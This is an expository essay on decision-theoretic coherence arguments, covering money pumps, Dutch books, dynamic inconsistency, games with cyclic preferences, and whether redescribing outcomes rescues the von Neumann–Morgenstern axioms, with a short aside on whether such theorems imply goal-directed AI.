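# Cyclic and Time-Inconsistent Human Preferences, and What They Show About Coherence Theorems

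## Preference axioms, money pumps and Dutch books

Decision theory is the study of how a person's choices ought to fit with her beliefs and desires. Under its standard account, expected utility theory, a rational person assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome and ranks gambles by their average utility, weighted by probability. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived the modern form of the theory from a few simple conditions on preference, known as axioms.

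Real people violate these conditions. Some prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some have preferences that reverse as time passes, or that depend on what might have happened but did not. The traditional objection to such preferences is that a trader who knew about them could offer the person a series of deals, each of which she would accept, that together would leave her poorer with nothing in return. Many theorists have concluded that a rational person must therefore maximize expected utility.

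### Preferences, outcomes and lotteries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats preference as a comparative judgment, in which preferring A to B means finding A more desirable or choice-worthy. Many economists instead define preference by behavior, so that preferring A to B just means being disposed to choose A.

The basic relation is "at least as good as", written A ≽ B. A person strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when she finds A at least as good as B but does not find B at least as good as A. She is indifferent when she finds each at least as good as the other. When she finds neither at least as good as the other, she has a preferential gap. A small bonus can distinguish a gap from indifference. If she is indifferent between an apple and an orange, she should strictly prefer the apple plus a penny to the orange, but if she has a gap, adding the penny may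 not give her a preference.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. "Gets the job" is not a final outcome for someone who also minds having bribed her way into it. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and an outcome that is certain counts as a lottery with one prize. Lotteries can also have other lotteries as prizes, in which case the ordinary laws of probability reduce them to a single list of outcomes and probabilities.

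### The four axioms and what they prove

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are conditions on one person's preferences over lotteries.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. At an ice-cream counter, a customer wants vanilla more, wants chocolate more, or would be equally happy with either.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who likes the train at least as much as the bus, and the bus at least as much as driving, likes the train at least as much as driving.
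- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then some probability p makes her indifferent between B and a lottery with chance p of A and chance 1 − p of C. People cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill, though the crossing carries a minute chance of death.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then for any C and any p, a lottery with chance p of A and otherwise C is at least as good as a lottery with chance p of B and otherwise C. A family that prefers a picnic at the lake to one in the park should still prefer it when rain, equally likely at both, would send them to the same café.

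None of the four axioms is beyond dispute. Completeness is easy to accept for choices between ice cream flavors, but harder for an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which the options are two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Completeness holds automatically if preference is only choice behavior, since a person who has to choose will pick something, but it can fail if preference is a judgment, since she may not have made one.

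Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the four axioms together are equivalent to having preferences that fit expected utility. For lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, a person satisfies all four if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that she finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a lottery L, with outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on at probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, is

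EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

The utilities come from the person's own attitude to risk. Suppose she likes a holiday in Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If u(Amsterdam) is 0 and u(Cardiff) is 1, then u(Bangkok) must be 3/4. She would therefore give up Bangkok for an 80% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, but not for a 70% chance. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If u(Amsterdam) is 1 and u(Cardiff) is 5, then u(Bangkok) is 4.

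This is called a representation theorem because the utilities represent rankings that a person already has. She need never have calculated anything to satisfy the axioms. The proof gives her no reason to satisfy them, but it does show that if she breaks even one, no assignment of numbers will fit her preferences. If her preferences form a cycle, for example, u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself. Someone who is happy with her cycle can accept this and do without the numbers. The money pump is an attempt to give her a reason to avoid cycles.

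### The professor who pays for every swap

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) introduced the first example of this kind in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, and credited Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration. A candidate, Mr. S., can become a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He thinks an extra $500 is too little to make up for the prestige lost by dropping one rank, so he prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But the $1,000 difference between full and assistant is enough to outweigh rank, so he prefers assistant to full.

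Suppose Mr. S. is about to become an assistant professor. The department head, who knows his preferences, offers him the associate post for $25, and he pays. The head then offers him the full professorship for another $25, and he pays again. He has now spent $50 to move from the assistant post to the full professorship, even though he prefers the assistant post when comparing the two directly. The head next offers to return him to the assistant post, "provided", and Davidson and colleagues break off at that word. If the third swap also costs $25, Mr. S. is back where he started and $75 poorer, and nothing in his preferences prevents another round. Gustafsson tells the story with bribes of $20, for a loss of $60 per round.

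The scheme works only if Mr. S. prefers each new post by enough to cover the bribe and takes each offer as it comes. Whether he would still pay if he saw the whole series in advance is disputed. His preferences must also stay fixed. Davidson and colleagues considered the objection that a person could reasonably rank x above y and y above z today, then z above x tomorrow. They replied that x today and x tomorrow are then different alternatives, so the preferences are not cyclic.

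Their main complaint was not about the bribes but that Mr. S. cannot make a rational choice, which they held to be one to which the chooser prefers no alternative. Whichever post he takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson doubts that they meant the story of the department head to prove more than that. Levy (2014) criticizes even this simpler complaint in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, pointing out that Mr. S.'s rankings of the posts two at a time do not settle what he prefers when all three are available. He might pick at random, or consider the three together and judge them differently, and be content with what he gets.

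### Betting on rain and on no rain

The axioms above take probabilities as given, as in a raffle with a known number of tickets. Usually people aren't given the odds and have to rely on their own degrees of confidence, which philosophers call credences. A companion argument, dating back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, is meant to show that credences must obey the laws of probability. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the argument's starting assumption, which is that a person has credence p in a claim exactly when she values at p dollars a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise.

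Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it will not. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not, and a bookmaker sells her both.

| Weather | Rain ticket pays | No-rain ticket pays | She paid | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $1.00 | $0.00 | $1.20 | −$0.20 |
| No rain | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.20 | −$0.20 |

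Each ticket's price was fair by her own estimate, but buying both loses her 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. The bookmaker doesn't need a forecast, and as Hájek remarks, he could be an idiot or a kindly benefactor who sold her the tickets by accident. Someone only 40% confident of each possibility would lose the same amount by selling both tickets for 80 cents in total and paying out a dollar. The loss disappears only when the two credences add up to 100%, as the laws of probability require when exactly one of two possibilities must be true.

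The general theorem is that betting prices that violate the laws of probability always allow a Dutch book. In 1955, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse, that prices that obey the laws never allow one. Hájek insists that the Dutch book argument needs both halves, because a bad outcome is a reason to obey the laws only if obeying them helps avoid it. Death, for example, is no reason to obey them, since people die whether or not they do.

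The bettor's prices can also guarantee her a profit. If a careless bookmaker buys both tickets from her at 60 cents each, she takes in $1.20, pays out $1 and gains 20 cents whether or not it rains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek calls the corresponding argument a "Czech Book" and thinks a more carefully worded Dutch Book argument withstands it. The Czech Book is still awkward for anyone who thinks her credences are flawed because they lose money.

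The philosopher David Lewis, whom Levy quotes, offers a better diagnosis. Lewis observed that sneaky bookmakers are rare and that one can always refuse to deal with them. On his account, a Dutch book shows that its victim holds contradictory opinions about the value of a single transaction. The rain bettor does this, since anyone can see that the two tickets together are worth exactly a dollar, but the values she gives them separately add up to $1.20.

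### Plans that do not last

Dynamic inconsistency occurs when a person makes a plan and later prefers to depart from it, though she has learned nothing unforeseen. Someone who takes another route on hearing that a bridge has unexpectedly closed is not dynamically inconsistent. Mr. S. and the rain bettor are not examples of dynamic inconsistency either, because they do not change their minds.

The stock example is Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens' island to get home to Ithaca. Before he sets out, he would most like to hear the sirens' song unbound and then sail home. His second choice is to get home tied to the mast, because that is humiliating, and his last is to stay on the island forever. But he knows that once he hears the song, he will want to stay.

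What happens to Ulysses depends on whether he takes his later choices into account. A myopic chooser ignores her later choices, so a myopic Ulysses sails unbound, as the first step toward the outcome he likes best, and never gets home. (Some writers call this chooser "naive". Gustafsson reserves "myopic" for someone who treats each choice as the only one she will ever make, as Mr. S. does, and "naive" for someone who picks the best overall plan without asking whether she will stick to it.) A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices, working backward from the last, and adapts to them. A sophisticated Ulysses sees that sailing unbound leads to the island, so he has himself tied up.

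A resolute chooser sticks to the plan she made at the start, so a resolute Ulysses would listen to the song, stay on course and get everything he originally wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this option for him because the song changes what he wants, and it also raises a doubt about resolute choice in general. If keeping to a plan matters to someone, her preferences at the moment of choice should already reflect that. If it does not matter to her, it is hard to see what it would mean for her to choose against everything she now prefers. Defenders of resolute choice, including Edward McClennen and Mark Machina, have used it mainly to defend preferences that violate independence.

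### Cyclic, inconsistent, exploitable, irrational

It is tempting to run these failings together, as though a person with one of them had them all. She need not.

Preferences can be cyclic without changing over time. Gustafsson mentions a convinced democrat who prefers whatever the majority prefers. Suppose a third of the voters rank three policies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then favor A over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds C over A, so her preferences are cyclic. They stay the same from day to day, so she never abandons a plan because they have changed. If she chooses a policy by lot and declines all later offers to swap, no trader gains anything from her. Gustafsson still holds that cyclic preferences are irrational, but he needs a long argument for this. Irrationality is not part of the meaning of "cyclic", and each of her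 preferences follows from her principle.

Ulysses's preferences are dynamically inconsistent but not cyclic. He can rank his options from best to worst without a cycle both on shore and within earshot of the sirens, though the two rankings differ. Once he is tied up, nobody is making money from him. Some philosophers fault his conduct as a whole because he ends up with a worse outcome than sailing home unbound, but most would call his decision at the dock sensible.

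Someone can be exploitable even when nothing is wrong with their preferences or plans. Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both the planet Venus. A stargazer who does not know this, and thinks they are equally likely to be one body or two, will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if they are two, and is certain to lose the 50 cents. Hájek uses the identity of Hesperus and Phosphorus to show that some sure losses involve no irrationality, since doubt may be what the evidence supports. Gustafsson concludes that losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality, so a convincing money pump has to work on a person who knows the whole set-up beforehand.

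A person can also be irrational while avoiding all three. Hájek gives the example of someone who would rather face a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars than lose a penny for certain. That preference can satisfy every axiom on the list.

### The argument in three steps

With these distinctions in place, the case against people who break the axioms goes like this:

1. Anyone who violates the axioms exposes herself to a sure loss.
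2. Exposing oneself to a sure loss is irrational.
3. So rational agents maximize expected utility.

The story of Mr. S. supports only a small part of the first step, because it concerns transitivity and each of the other axioms needs its own scheme. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the claim for almost all violations, in terms of dominated strategies. A dominated strategy is a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Money is just a convenient stand-in for what the agent cares about. Gustafsson believes he has compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something that falls just short of one for continuity. People often call results of this kind coherence theorems, but they disagree about which ones deserve the name.

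The second step, concluding that the person is irrational, takes more than the observation that losing money is bad. In *Money-Pump Arguments* Gustafsson relies on two principles. One is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free. The other is that if a combination of preferences would force a person into an irrational choice in even one possible situation, it is irrational in every situation, even for someone who never meets a trader. He thinks whether you are rational should not depend on luck. Hájek uses the opposite intuition to argue against a literal reading of the Dutch book. Going to Venice exposes you to the possibility of a painful death there, but that alone is hardly a reason to stay away. It depends on how likely you think such a death is.

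The third step uses the representation theorem, so "maximize" can only mean having preferences that fit some utility function. This step also needs a counterpart to the converse theorem about bets, because if a trader could pump expected utility maximizers too, there would be little reason to become one. Some critics say a trader could do so with an infinite series of offers. Gustafsson replies that maximizers who look ahead escape even then.

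## Play: wanting each state to give way to the next

In a children's game, someone who pays to end up where she started may still get something in return, but the case against cyclic preferences depends on the assumption that she gets nothing.

Take a game of chase in which a girl is always in one of three states: free, chased or caught. When she is free, she wants her father to chase her. When he is chasing her, she would rather he caught her, because a chase with no catch at the end is just running. Once he has caught her, she wants him to let go. So she prefers chased to free, caught to chased, and free to caught. If each arrow points to the state she prefers, her preferences look like this:

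free → chased → caught → free → …

Now suppose her father takes one sweet for each change. She starts free, with 40 sweets. She gives him one to start the chase, one to be caught and one to be released, which leaves her free again with 37 sweets. Mr. S. paid his department head in the same way. If we knew only about the three states and the sweets, we would have to conclude that the father is running a money pump on his daughter.

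*a confusion about preference orderings*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, uses diagrams like this one to show what the conclusion depends on. If the three states cover everything the girl cares about, going around the loop does her no harm, since she ends up with nothing she cares about changed. It harms her only if she also cares about the sweets. "Free with 40 sweets" and "free with 37 sweets" are then different states, and she can't return to the first because each trip around uses up sweets that nobody replaces.

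### What the sweets buy

She may also care about the fun of moving between the three states, which the states themselves may leave out. Suppose each change is worth three sweets to her for the first ten rounds, and nothing after that because she is tired. Each round has three changes, so she gives up three sweets per round and, for the first ten rounds, gets nine sweets' worth of enjoyment.

| Rounds played | Sweets left | Fun so far, valued in sweets | Total |
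|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 37 | 9 | 46 |
| 5 | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 11 | 7 | 90 | 97 |
| 13 | 1 | 90 | 91 |

She makes a net gain of six sweets in each of the first ten rounds, then stops because an eleventh would lose her three sweets and give her nothing. Her total after n changes is 40 + 2n up to the thirtieth change and 130 − n after that, so it peaks after ten rounds.

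Suppose she has a sister who has the same three preferences about the states but gets no fun out of the changes. The sister also pays a sweet each time, and for ten rounds nobody watching could tell the girls apart. But the sister has as much reason to pay in round eleven as in round one, so she keeps going through thirteen rounds. She spends her last sweet on starting a chase and has none left to pay for ending it.

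The sister followed a dominated strategy, since she could have stood still and kept her sweets. Standing still would have left the girl with more sweets but less fun, so her strategy wasn't dominated. She can also rank whole afternoons without a cycle: ten rounds are better than five, and five are better than none. These are preferences over histories, meaning how events unfold and not only the state they end in. A commenter under *a confusion about preference orderings* makes the same point about an agent who likes a history that goes in circles. On the orthodox theory, that agent is rational even if she pays for every lap.

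Another proposal, from a commenter under *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments*, is to stop treating preferences as rankings of states. Preferences might be more like gradients. In any situation, there are some directions a person wants to move in, and these may change as she moves. This is an equally good description of the girl and her sister, so we can't use it to tell which of them is wasting her sweets.

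What separates them in this story is the value of the fun, and I-made-it-up numbers are cheap.

Anyone could excuse any behavior by inventing a pleasure to go with it, so we need independent evidence that the pleasure is real.

### A circle of taxi rides

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tells the best-known modern versions of the money pump in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one of them, a customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then swaps for free to onion and again to mushroom, so he ends up with the slice he would have had anyway and has lost a penny.

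The other version, which Yudkowsky credits to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, is about a traveler who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. He will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. His preferences have the same structure as those of the girl in the garden, with three cities in place of her three states and taxi fares in place of her sweets. People usually take taxis to get somewhere, so we assume he is wasting his money.

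In her post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, doubts that every capable mind has to become a VNM-agent (short for von Neumann–Morgenstern). She means an expected utility maximizer whose utility function never changes. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the standard Dutch book arguments seemed a pretty good reason to be one. He wrote that he doesn't know exactly what he cares about, but he wouldn't take a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another one back at any price, "unless I really like driving in taxis".

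Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought this was circular. He agreed that Dutch book arguments have force against someone who cares only about the state of the world in the distant future. But someone who also cares about other things can be told that her behavior is Dutch-bookable and answer, "OK, but I still want to behave that way." In Byrnes's variation on the pizza story, the customer has no preference about pizza and just enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, so he is getting the entertainment he wants for little money.

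Salamon added Byrnes's point to a list of assumptions she thought people made when applying the theorem to real minds. Habryka answered that the axioms, apart from independence, don't rely on any of these assumptions. He thought a person could care about the process as well as the result and still satisfy the axioms.

The two of them are closer than they sound, since neither has to say that the man teasing the waiter is making a mistake. Byrnes objects that once outcomes can include things like the waiter's trips to the kitchen, it becomes "true but trivial" that a person should have a utility function. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that you can claim to be safe from Dutch books only relative to some account of what counts as a loss, and that you will mind those losses only if you care about what the account counts as lost.

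But too many people could give Byrnes's reply. The sister, for example, could truthfully say in every round that she still wants to behave that way.

### Trying to win without caring about winning

If the girl would rather be caught than chased, it is puzzling that she runs as fast as she can, and that the game would be no fun if she didn't.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers an answer in *Games Unlike Life* (2023). He distinguishes a player's local goal, what she aims at during the game, from her larger purpose, her reason for playing. A basketball player's local goal is to make baskets, and her larger purpose might be exercise. In what Nguyen calls striving play, the player really tries to win, but winning isn't why she plays. She didn't care about winning before the game and won't afterward. For the girl, the local goal is getting away, and the larger purpose is the whole chase, including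 the catch.

This builds on an older idea from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. The obstacles in golf are unnecessary because a golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole could walk over and drop it in.

The larger purpose can differ between players who share the same goal. Nguyen describes four people at a climbing gym who are all trying to get up the same route. One is training her footwork, one enjoys moving gracefully, one is showing off to friends, and one is keeping a scorecard of every climb in the gym.

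A player who takes up a goal for an hour can suffer a kind of loss that doesn't require cyclic preferences. Suppose a woman plays chess against her phone for an hour on Sundays. A hard-fought hour is worth $10 to her whether she wins or loses, and winning in itself is worth nothing to her before or after the game. Halfway through, she loses her queen. At that moment she would pay $5 to win. The app's maker sells queens back for $2, so she buys one and wins a few minutes later. She has had half an hour of good chess, worth $5, and has paid $2 for a victory she no longer cares about, which leaves her with $3 of value when she could have had $10.

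During the game, the queen seemed like a bargain to her. By the standards she holds before and after it, she is $7 worse off: $2 went to the app's maker, and the other $5 is the value of the chess she didn't get to play. If she had seen this coming, she could have turned off purchases before the first move, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. Her case is easier to judge than that of someone whose preferences shift over months or years, because she holds the same view before and after the game and departs from it for half an hour.

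A game's design can make this sort of purchase especially destructive. In the board game *Tigris & Euphrates*, one of Nguyen's examples, players collect several kinds of goods and score only for the kind they have least of. So they spend the game building up whatever they are short of and attacking other players where they are weak. A player who could simply buy what she was short of would score better but have almost nothing left to do.

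Not every player would be worse off for accepting the offer. Nguyen lists being a winner among people's larger purposes, and someone who plays for that might think $2 a fair price, unless she feels a bought win doesn't count. Camp, one of the two philosophers Nguyen is replying to, objects that our enduring goals influence what we do in games all the time. If she is right, the woman may remember that she sat down to play chess and refuse to buy back her queen.

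### Telling a purchase from a pump

We can't tell whether people are being pumped just by watching what they do. *Consistencies as meta-preferences* gives the example of the writer's favorite movie, which depends on his mood. He would like more control over his changes of mood, but he doesn't want to get rid of them. To find out whether someone is inconsistent, we need to know what she thinks of her own preferences, or at least how she would respond to offers she hasn't yet had.

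One such offer is to sell her the whole sequence for a single payment. The girl would pay 30 sweets for ten rounds, since they are worth 90 to her. Her sister would refuse to pay three sweets to end up where she started. The traveler who only cares about which city he is in would likewise refuse to buy a round trip, while the man who likes taxis might book a taxi for the afternoon. The pump depends on charging for each step separately, so that the victim never has to consider the total. A commenter under *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments* suggests the grim example of serial monogamists, who feel each step is taking them toward something good but would never endorse the whole cycle.

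But someone could refuse the single payment without being pumped. The girl might not want to pay for ten rounds in advance in case she is tired after six, and part of the fun may be not knowing when her father will start running.

The father could make a second offer, to give back the three sweets if they agree that the round has already happened. The sister should take the deal, because she will be free either way. The girl will protest that they haven't played. A joke in the discussion under *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* illustrates the same point. It calls toll roads a money pump because people pay to drive one way and then pay again to drive back, which ignores what they did in between.

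In the taxi case, we can also test for cyclic preferences by reversing the route. A man who enjoys the ride should be about as happy to go from San Francisco to San Jose, then Berkeley, then home. The traveler with cyclic preferences won't pay for even the first leg, since he prefers San Francisco to San Jose. This test doesn't work for the chase. The girl wouldn't enjoy her loop backward either, but that is because the fun of being caught depends on being chased first.

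Whether she stops is weaker evidence. The girl stops when she is no longer having fun, whereas her sister stops when the sweets run out. But if the girl never got tired, she would also spend all 40 sweets, and she would get 120 sweets' worth of fun for them. And a victim may stop early because someone has explained the trick to her. So it matters why someone stops and whether she can. Nguyen thinks games are good for us partly because we can put one down and try another. He is much more critical of Twitter, which supplies the goals in the form of likes, retweets and follows. He thinks people who adopt those goals undermine their own autonomy.

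The last test is whether the person approves afterward. A commenter under *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* says their mother occasionally takes $40 to a casino and bets it a nickel at a time. She comes home ahead about one time in four, and the other times she isn't upset, because she went to have fun. She does well on the other tests too, since the $40 is close to a single payment for the evening and she stops when she has bet it all. *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* notes that the usual argument assumes a rational person must want to win her bets, when she might enjoy the wager even at poor odds.

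Approval can mislead in both directions. People talk themselves into having enjoyed things they paid for, and they regret sensible purchases, such as a ticket to a movie that turned out to be dull. The chess player's answers depend on when we ask her. In the middle of the game she would love to skip to the victory, but an hour earlier she would have said that skipping to it defeated the purpose. Her judgment before and after the game seems a better guide to whether the queen was worth buying, because she had that purpose all along and took up the aim of winning only in order to play.

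Addicted gamblers are a harder case. In the same discussion, Richard Kennaway offered casinos as an example of money-pumping, because the habitual gambler would rather have money than not and would also rather make a losing bet than not. Someone replied that the gambler is paying for the gambling itself, and someone else objected that this doesn't account for gamblers who want to quit and can't. Another commenter had heard that badly addicted gamblers play for the trance and find a jackpot an unpleasant distraction from it. If so, such a gambler would turn down an offer to skip to the end, even with his stake refunded, so he is getting something for his money. But he doesn't stop when he wants to, and afterward he doesn't approve of having played.

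The commenters didn't agree on what to call this. One compared it to a scene in the movie *Flight* in which Nicole, a drug addict, calls her dealer while praying that he won't pick up. On his view, two parts of her are fighting for control and the winner gets the service it asked for, so nobody is money-pumping her. One reply to this view was that parts of a person aren't like separate people who can trade and then part ways, because a gambler who gradually ruins himself harms all of himself.

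## Whether finer descriptions of outcomes remove the cycle

The most common defense of cyclic preferences is that we have described the options too coarsely, and that the cycle will disappear once the description covers everything the person cares about. For example, the girl who pays to be chased looks inconsistent only if we leave the fun out of the description. This defense depends on when two outcomes count as the same, a question philosophers call the individuation of outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, treat redescription as a strategy for defending the axioms. The strategy works very well, but the trouble is that it can make anyone's preferences look consistent.

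### Maurice and the polite guest

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out the standard example, which comes from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and home over Rome because cities bore him. But he chooses mountaineering over home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could have climbed. He doesn't think it cowardly to visit Rome instead of climbing, since he sees that as cultured.

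So Maurice prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. That is a cycle, but he has a reason for each step, and it seems harsh to call him irrational. To get rid of the cycle, we can split "home" in two:

home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home as a coward

There are now four outcomes in order from best to worst, and we could give them utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

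The economist Amartya Sen's polite guest has a similar problem. In the version told by Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, a friend offers her two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one she leaves. She takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. When the choice is between the two apples, though, she takes the small one to be polite. This time we can split the big apple:

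big apple, friend gets the orange ≻ orange ≻ small apple ≻ big apple, friend gets the small apple

Good manners can make a person's choice between two options depend on what else is available. Suppose a guest likes cake but never takes the largest slice. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. If there is also a large slice, she takes the medium one. No ranking of the slices by size fits both choices, because the first puts small above medium and the second puts medium above small. But the choices don't conflict if taking the medium slice when it is the largest counts as a different outcome from taking it when a larger one is available.

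The split in the fruit example is easier to accept than Maurice's. Anyone can see which piece of fruit the friend ends up with, and the friend could offer "big apple for you, small apple for me" as an alternative to anything, including no dessert at all. Maurice can get "home as a coward" only by turning down the mountaineering trip. Theorists have split outcomes in similar ways to handle other cases, such as Mark Machina's example of a mother who would rather toss a coin for a treat than give it to either child outright.

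We can easily invent more people like Maurice. According to Filipović, we only need someone who cares about at least two things that matter in some pairings of the options and not in others.

### Where the splitting ends

Filipović also describes an investor called Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat stock to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative, but thinks Fiat is a good buy when Renault is the alternative. Few people would call this rational. Yet Herb can use Maurice's defense word for word:

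Fiat when the alternative is Renault ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen

Anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". If we split B and C in the same way, no outcome appears in more than one of the three choices, so the choices can't form a cycle. Broome asked where this kind of splitting would end.

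It ends with complete histories of the world. Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch. The proof that it is an expected utility maximizer takes two lines:

1. Let u(h) = 1 for every history h in which the robot twitches at every moment, and let u(h) = 0 for every other history.
2. Twitching has an expected utility of 1 whatever the robot believes, and no behavior could have more, so the robot maximizes expected utility.

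The same trick works for any other behavior. Let π be a rule that assigns a next action to every possible history, and let u(h) = 1 if each action in h is the one π assigns at that point, and 0 otherwise. Then anyone who follows π maximizes the expected value of u. This includes Mr. S., whose rule is to pay $25 whenever the department head offers him a post he prefers to the one he has. Ranking gambles over histories by the expected value of u also satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

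Someone could still have cyclic preferences among three complete histories, so the axioms still have content as a claim about her mind, but no behavior could show that she had broken them.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the twitching robot to criticize an argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, any sufficiently intelligent system will avoid sure losses and therefore maximize expected utility, which means it will pursue goals in a way that could be dangerous. The robot maximizes expected utility but doesn't pursue anything we would ordinarily call a goal. Shah concluded that the argument needs further assumptions, either about the world or about which utility functions a system is likely to have.

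A reviewer of Shah's post worried that readers had wrongly concluded that the theorems are never informative about real systems. The reviewer thought the theorems become trivial only if we choose a trivial notion of outcomes, and noted that even a bacterium swimming in search of food has limited resources that it can use well or badly. Shah agreed about the bacterium, because what counts as a resource is often obvious when we consider a particular system. He was objecting to arguments that start only from the fact that a system is intelligent.

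### Broome's limit

Broome restricts the splitting by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Alternatively, we can let people split outcomes as they like, but require them to be indifferent between the two halves unless there is a justifier. Under either rule, Herb's preferences are inconsistent if nothing justifies preferring one Fiat purchase to the other, because he then has to find the two equally good, but he ranks one above Renault and the other below Volkswagen.

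It is less clear whether Maurice may count staying home as two different outcomes. As Filipović reads Broome, Maurice may do so if staying home after turning down the mountain really is cowardly, because the cowardice makes staying home worse. Mamou takes the same rule to imply that the two are one outcome. If careful readers can disagree about what the rule implies for Broome's own example, the rule will be hard to apply to anyone else.

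Filipović makes the problem harder by changing Maurice's reason. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing this after turning down real ones. If feeling silly is a justifier, Herb's hatred of buying Fiat seems to be one too, since it is also a bad feeling brought on by a particular alternative. If feeling silly isn't a justifier, Maurice might wonder why he should obey a rule that makes him ignore something he minds.

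The deeper objection is that Broome has brought judgments about good and bad reasons into a theory that was supposed to be formal. Part of the appeal of expected utility theory is that it leaves people free to want what they like. The philosopher David Hume, whom Mamou quotes, held that a man could prefer the end of the world to a scratch on his finger without being unreasonable. Many decision theorists hold a moderate version of this view, on which no preference is irrational by itself, but a combination of preferences can be. The objection would not trouble Broome, because he was arguing against the moderate view. He thinks its defenders must accept either that some preferences are irrational in themselves or that consistency puts no limits on anyone's choices.

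The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the simple rule of maximizing expected utility and put the constraints on the utility function. For example, we might let outcomes include feelings of regret and restrict how much utility a person can lose through regret. Schwarz notes that Baccelli and Mongin think modeling regret this way would be "utterly unpractical", and allows that they may be right. We would still have to decide which constraints are reasonable, and Herb could object to those too.

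### Asking Maurice to imagine it

The philosopher James Dreier tried to find a limit that depends only on a person's own preferences. If Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, then transitivity requires him to prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He will never face that choice, because staying home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is an option. Dreier thinks Maurice can still imagine the choice. If Maurice would go mountaineering even if staying home weren't cowardly, then cowardice doesn't explain his choices and his preferences really are inconsistent.

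This should expose someone who has made up an excuse, but it will not expose a sincere Herb, who can report that buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault seems better to him than buying Volkswagen. Filipović concludes that Dreier's requirement is too weak, because people with any cycle could also have imaginary preferences that fit it.

Mamou adds that we have to know which outcome to split. He imagines a woman, Mauricette, who has the same cycle as Maurice but for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Italy when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. If we ask her Maurice's question, she will say she prefers the mountains to home whether or not staying home would be cowardly, and she will fail a test she ought to pass, because we should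 have split "Rome" instead. Dreier could ask about every possible split, but Mamou finds it implausible that people must go through all these imaginary choices to show that they are rational.

### Fixing the description before the choices

Mamou proposes settling the description of the outcomes before looking at the choices. The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed a version of expected utility theory, wrote that a description must "leave no relevant aspect undescribed". If so, Maurice must either claim that home, Rome and mountaineering cover everything he cares about, in which case his preferences are irrational, or include cowardice, in which case they are not. Mamou thinks we should use a separate theory to decide which descriptions are acceptable. If we used the same theory to judge both the description and the choices, we could excuse any inconsistent choice by blaming the description.

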